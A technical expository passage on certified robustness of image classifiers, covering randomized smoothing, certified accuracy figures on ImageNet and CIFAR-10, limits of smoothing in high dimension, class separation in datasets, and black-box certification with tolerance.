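Developers who smooth neural networks train on noisy data and then take a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, as TPaS does. The theorem for TPaS justifies combining these steps, but it requires an impossibly large sample for images. Developers instead rely on a theorem for Gaussian noise, and that theorem gives a guarantee for one input at a time.

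### Randomized smoothing

The standard method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Train a network h on images with Gaussian noise added, so that every pixel value changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ.
2. To classify an input, add fresh noise to many copies of it, run h on each copy and return the most common label.
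3. To certify the prediction, use the vote to calculate a radius within which no perturbation can change the most common label.

With two classes, suppose that h gives the winning label to a share p of all noisy copies of x. The smoothed classifier then gives that label to every input closer to x than

σΦ⁻¹(p),

measured in Euclidean distance. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 1 could change a single value by the full range, or a thousand values by 8/255 each.

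In the proof, the worst network consistent with p is a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation and lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving x a distance s towards the boundary reduces the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, a move of 0.8 reduces it from 99% to about 77%, and a move of 1.16 reduces it to 50%. No other network's winning share falls faster, so the radius holds for every network and is exact for a halfspace.

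A program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from random draws. If 990 of 1,000 draws agree, the radius it can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, it is about 1.15. Even if all draws in a sample of 10,000 agree, the program can certify at most about 3.2σ. With more than two classes, the exact radius also depends on the runner-up's share, but Cohen and colleagues assume that the runner-up receives all the remaining votes, which gives the same formula. According to *Position* (2025), certificates of this type have performed better than those based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence.

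A gap between two radii is useful here too. Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote can be almost tied, so an adversary can force a program that samples the vote to abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius at which the winner has a clear lead. In the example, the winning label keeps at least two thirds of the vote up to a distance of 0.95. The larger radius, 1.16, exceeds this by about 23%, which corresponds to γ = 0.23.

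### Certified accuracy

The certified accuracy at radius r is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table shows this percentage for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues, and the others come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

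| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | not given | 19 |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser, σ = 1 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, σ varies by input | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing, σ varies by input | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Most of the improvement since 2019 comes from passing each noisy image through a diffusion model, which removes much of the noise before the network classifies the image. The second row contains a zero because, with 10,000 draws per image, the program could not certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 1.6 in that row.

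A small σ works best for small radii and a large σ for large ones, so Sun and colleagues use one smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image and another to label it. The certificate holds as long as the choice of σ is constant around the image, so the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This approach improves on the earlier adaptive method, Multiscale, at most radii. But a fixed σ of 0.5 still does better at every radius up to 1.5, so the advantage of the approach is that one system covers a wide range of radii.

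*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for another measure of distance, ℓ1, which adds up the changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the method's certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 3 is 76.1%, against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. However, the method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its figures are not directly comparable with certificates that make no assumptions about the network.

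### Certificates and PAC guarantees

A certificate guarantees that one trained classifier's prediction is constant around one input, but that prediction may be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every input 1 is constant at every radius but wrong on every input whose true label is 0.

A PAC guarantee bounds the learner's average robust loss over the distribution. It does not identify the inputs on which the learned classifier is robust, and if the benchmark is 0.3, the classifier may fail on 30% of inputs. The bagging learners from the previous section have this guarantee but do not provide a certificate for any input.

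Certified accuracy on a test set comes closer to a PAC guarantee because it uses the correct labels. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. If these images are independent draws from P, Hoeffding's inequality implies with about 95% confidence that the classifier's robust loss at that radius is at most about 57%. This bound holds for the distribution, but only for a classifier that has already been trained. It does not predict how well the same training method would work on other data or how many examples it would need.

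### Where practice departs from the theorem

The bounds grow with the input dimension d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). For γ = 0.1, the factor (1+1/γ)^d in the TPaS bound is about 10^3199. The learners that call robust ERM replace this factor with d ln(1+1/γ), which is about 7,400. This is still too large to be useful. With v equal to one million and ε = 0.05, the main term would be about 150 billion examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even without the dimension factor, the term would be v/ε, or 20 million. Tolerance is therefore not the only reason for the mismatch, since classical VC bounds are also far too pessimistic for large networks.

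**Training.** TPaS assumes an ordinary learner that can reach any required error on the perturbed data. For CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1, the required error would be below 10^(−3199). Developers train networks by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed in general to find a hypothesis in H with the lowest error. With σ = 0.5, the denoised classifier that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 73.5% even at radius 0, so more than a quarter of the images were misclassified or lacked a certificate.

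TPaS trains on a large uniform ball and votes over a much smaller one, while randomized smoothing uses the same Gaussian noise for both steps. A short calculation, which is not in these papers, shows that this difference removes the exponential factor.

Let e be the error of h on noisy data, averaged over P and the noise. If h mislabels at most a share Φ(−r/σ) of the noisy copies of x, the certificate covers radius r and the vote is correct. By Markov's inequality, as in the proof for TPaS,

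L^r(smoothed h) ≤ e/Φ(−r/σ).

With σ = r, the denominator is about 0.16, so an error of 1% on noisy data guarantees a robust loss of at most 6.3% in any dimension. The factor of 6.3 is small because a Gaussian moved by one standard deviation still largely overlaps its old position, whatever the dimension. By contrast, the share of a ball's volume filled by a slightly smaller ball shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows.

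The difficulty is now to make e small. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Tolerant realizability would therefore ensure a small e only if some hypothesis in H were robust at a radius of about 28. With r = σ, that means a γ of about 55. Real networks can have a moderate error on noisy data without being robust at such a large radius, because random noise rarely points towards another class. For example, if the boundary lies halfway between two images that are 10 apart, noise with σ = 0.5 would have to move an image ten standard deviations in that direction to cross it.

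Gaussian smoothing therefore needs a much weaker condition than tolerant realizability. However, the calculation gives a PAC guarantee only if the ordinary learner has one on noisy data. It also multiplies both the best noisy error in H and the learner's excess error by 6.3. A learner of this kind does not satisfy the tolerant requirement in the agnostic setting.

### Limits in high dimension

The Gaussian certificate uses Euclidean distance, and its formula does not contain d. Cohen and colleagues add that larger images can tolerate more noise. For instance, averaging each 4 × 4 block of an image reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four, while large shapes remain visible.

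Researchers often use a different measure, ℓ∞, under which the adversary may change every pixel value by up to r. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that smoothing then requires much more noise. Let g be the lead of the winning label over the runner-up, as a share of the vote. Any noise that protects every possible base classifier whenever the lead exceeds g must have a variance of at least the order of

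r²·d·(1 − g)/g²

in 99% of the pixel values. The variance therefore has to grow in proportion to the dimension.

The proof allows the base classifier to be any function, including one designed to detect whether the input has moved. Noise can protect such a classifier only by making the original and shifted inputs hard to tell apart. A change of r in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of r√d, so the noise must hide shifts of that length in many perpendicular directions.

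A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528. For r = 8/255 and g = 0.5, the constants in Blum and colleagues' proof imply an average noise of at least 0.6 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which would hide most of the image.

They also show that dividing a Euclidean certificate by √d gives close to the best ℓ∞ certificate that smoothing can provide. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 1.75 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of just over 8/255, and dual smoothing has a certified accuracy of 8.8% at that radius. On a 224 × 224 image, a Euclidean radius of 1.5 protects against a change of less than 1/255 to every value, which is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image.

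Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d among distributions that treat each pixel value independently. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) uses a geometric shape called the Wulff crystal to derive the best noise for a given set of perturbations, but proves this noise optimal only when the vote is close to a tie. Ashtiani and colleagues cite both this paper and work by Blum and colleagues for finding cases where smoothing fails.

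These limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier, so a method that uses more information about the network could avoid them. They don't contradict the TPaS theorem, which covers ℓ∞ balls, because that theorem assumes a base classifier with almost no errors anywhere in V(x), whereas Blum and colleagues assume only a lead in the vote at x. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues that handles ℓ∞ perturbations by dividing a fixed noise budget between two stages, but consider it not adaptable enough to individual inputs.

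### Do image classes leave enough room?

Tolerant realizability is impossible if the larger balls around images with different labels overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The last column below is not from their paper. It gives the largest γ at which the balls do not overlap, which is the distance divided by twice the attack radius, minus 1.

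| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Largest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 2.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 17 |

By this measure, all four datasets easily allow a tolerance of 0.1. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training examples, including an image that appears twice with different labels. Such a duplicate makes the lowest possible robust loss slightly positive at every radius. This hardly matters for a learner whose guarantee only adds ε to the benchmark. But the agnostic bound for TPaS multiplies the benchmark by 3(1+1/γ)^d, so even one conflicting pair in the distribution would make the bound vacuous at this dimension.

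Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier gives each input the label of the class with the closest member. If an adversary moves x by less than r, the new point is less than r from the class of x and more than r from every other class, so the label does not change. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets.

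This is evidence that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned. The classifier uses the distance to every image that could occur in a class, which a learner with a finite sample does not know. It also might not belong to a hypothesis class of moderate VC dimension, as tolerant realizability would require for a useful bound. Suppose a million images lie far apart and a coin flip determines each label. The classes are perfectly separated, so a robust classifier exists. But a learner with 10,000 examples has seen at most 1% of the images and can only guess the rest, so its average error is at least 49.5%.

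The same gap between the existence of a robust classifier and learning one appears in experiments with real labels, which are not random. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and attacked it at radius 0.031. Its accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The best method they tried, which included dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), reached 52.3% on the test images. These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

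*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also warns that robust learning may be impossible even when a robust classifier exists and ordinary learning succeeds. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of distributions. For each distribution, some classifier has perfect robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy.

The measurements also cover only finite datasets, so new images could lie closer together, although Yang and colleagues found slightly larger distances between test images and training images of other classes than between training images of different classes. And the measurements use ℓ∞ distance, while Gaussian certificates use Euclidean distance. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.212 in ℓ∞ could be anywhere from 0.212 to about 11.8 apart in Euclidean distance, so the measurements don't establish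 that balls of Euclidean radius 0.5 around these images are disjoint.

### Certifying a classifier from outside

Tolerance first appeared in work on certification, three years before tolerant learning was defined. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) consider a user who has bought a classifier h and wants to check its robustness. The user has a sample from P and can query h for the label of any input, but cannot look inside h. The user must estimate the robust loss L^U(h) to within ε using a limited number of queries.

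This is easy for halfspaces in the plane if the adversary's region is a diamond, the unit ball of the ℓ1 distance. A line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre, so querying the four corners around each sample point is enough to detect the cut.

If the region is a disc of radius 1, however, certification is impossible. Suppose all the probability is on the origin, with label 1, and h is a halfspace whose boundary almost touches the disc. Whatever points the certifier asks about, we can answer as if the boundary touched the disc at some place that the queries have not yet pinned down. Each answer rules out some of the possible places, but after any finite number of queries a whole arc can remain. We then choose a boundary that touches the disc within this arc and move it very slightly:

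- If it moves inwards, it cuts the disc, and the robust loss is 1.
- If it moves outwards, it misses the disc, and the robust loss is 0.

Both halfspaces are consistent with every answer, so the certifier's estimate is wrong by at least 1/2 for one of them. Ashtiani and colleagues prove the result for deterministic certifiers and leave randomized ones to future work.

Tolerant certification only requires an estimate between L^U(h) − ε and L^V(h) + ε, where V(x) is the disc of radius 1+γ. The certifier can now query the corners of a polygon that fits between the two discs, like the octagon used to choose test points in proper learning of halfspaces. If the decision boundary passes between the two discs, the robust loss is 0 at the smaller radius and 1 at the larger, so either answer is acceptable.

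With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, 738 sample points with eight queries each (5,904 queries in total) are enough for 95% confidence. The number of queries is of order 1/(√γ·ε²), so dividing γ by 100 multiplies it by only about ten.

The gap does not help a certifier detect isolated errors. Suppose each hypothesis labels a single point in the plane 1 and every other point 0, so that v = 1. If the certifier's queries all return 0, the point labeled 1 could still be inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one. The robust loss is 1 at both radii in the first case and 0 at both in the second, and no finite number of queries can distinguish the two cases.

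Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier before certifying it. A third party can compute the Gaussian certificate using only label queries to the base classifier, and the vote removes isolated errors. However, the certificate gives only a lower bound on the radius within which the prediction is constant. It can fail to certify a prediction that is robust even at the larger radius, so on its own it does not meet the definition of tolerant certification.
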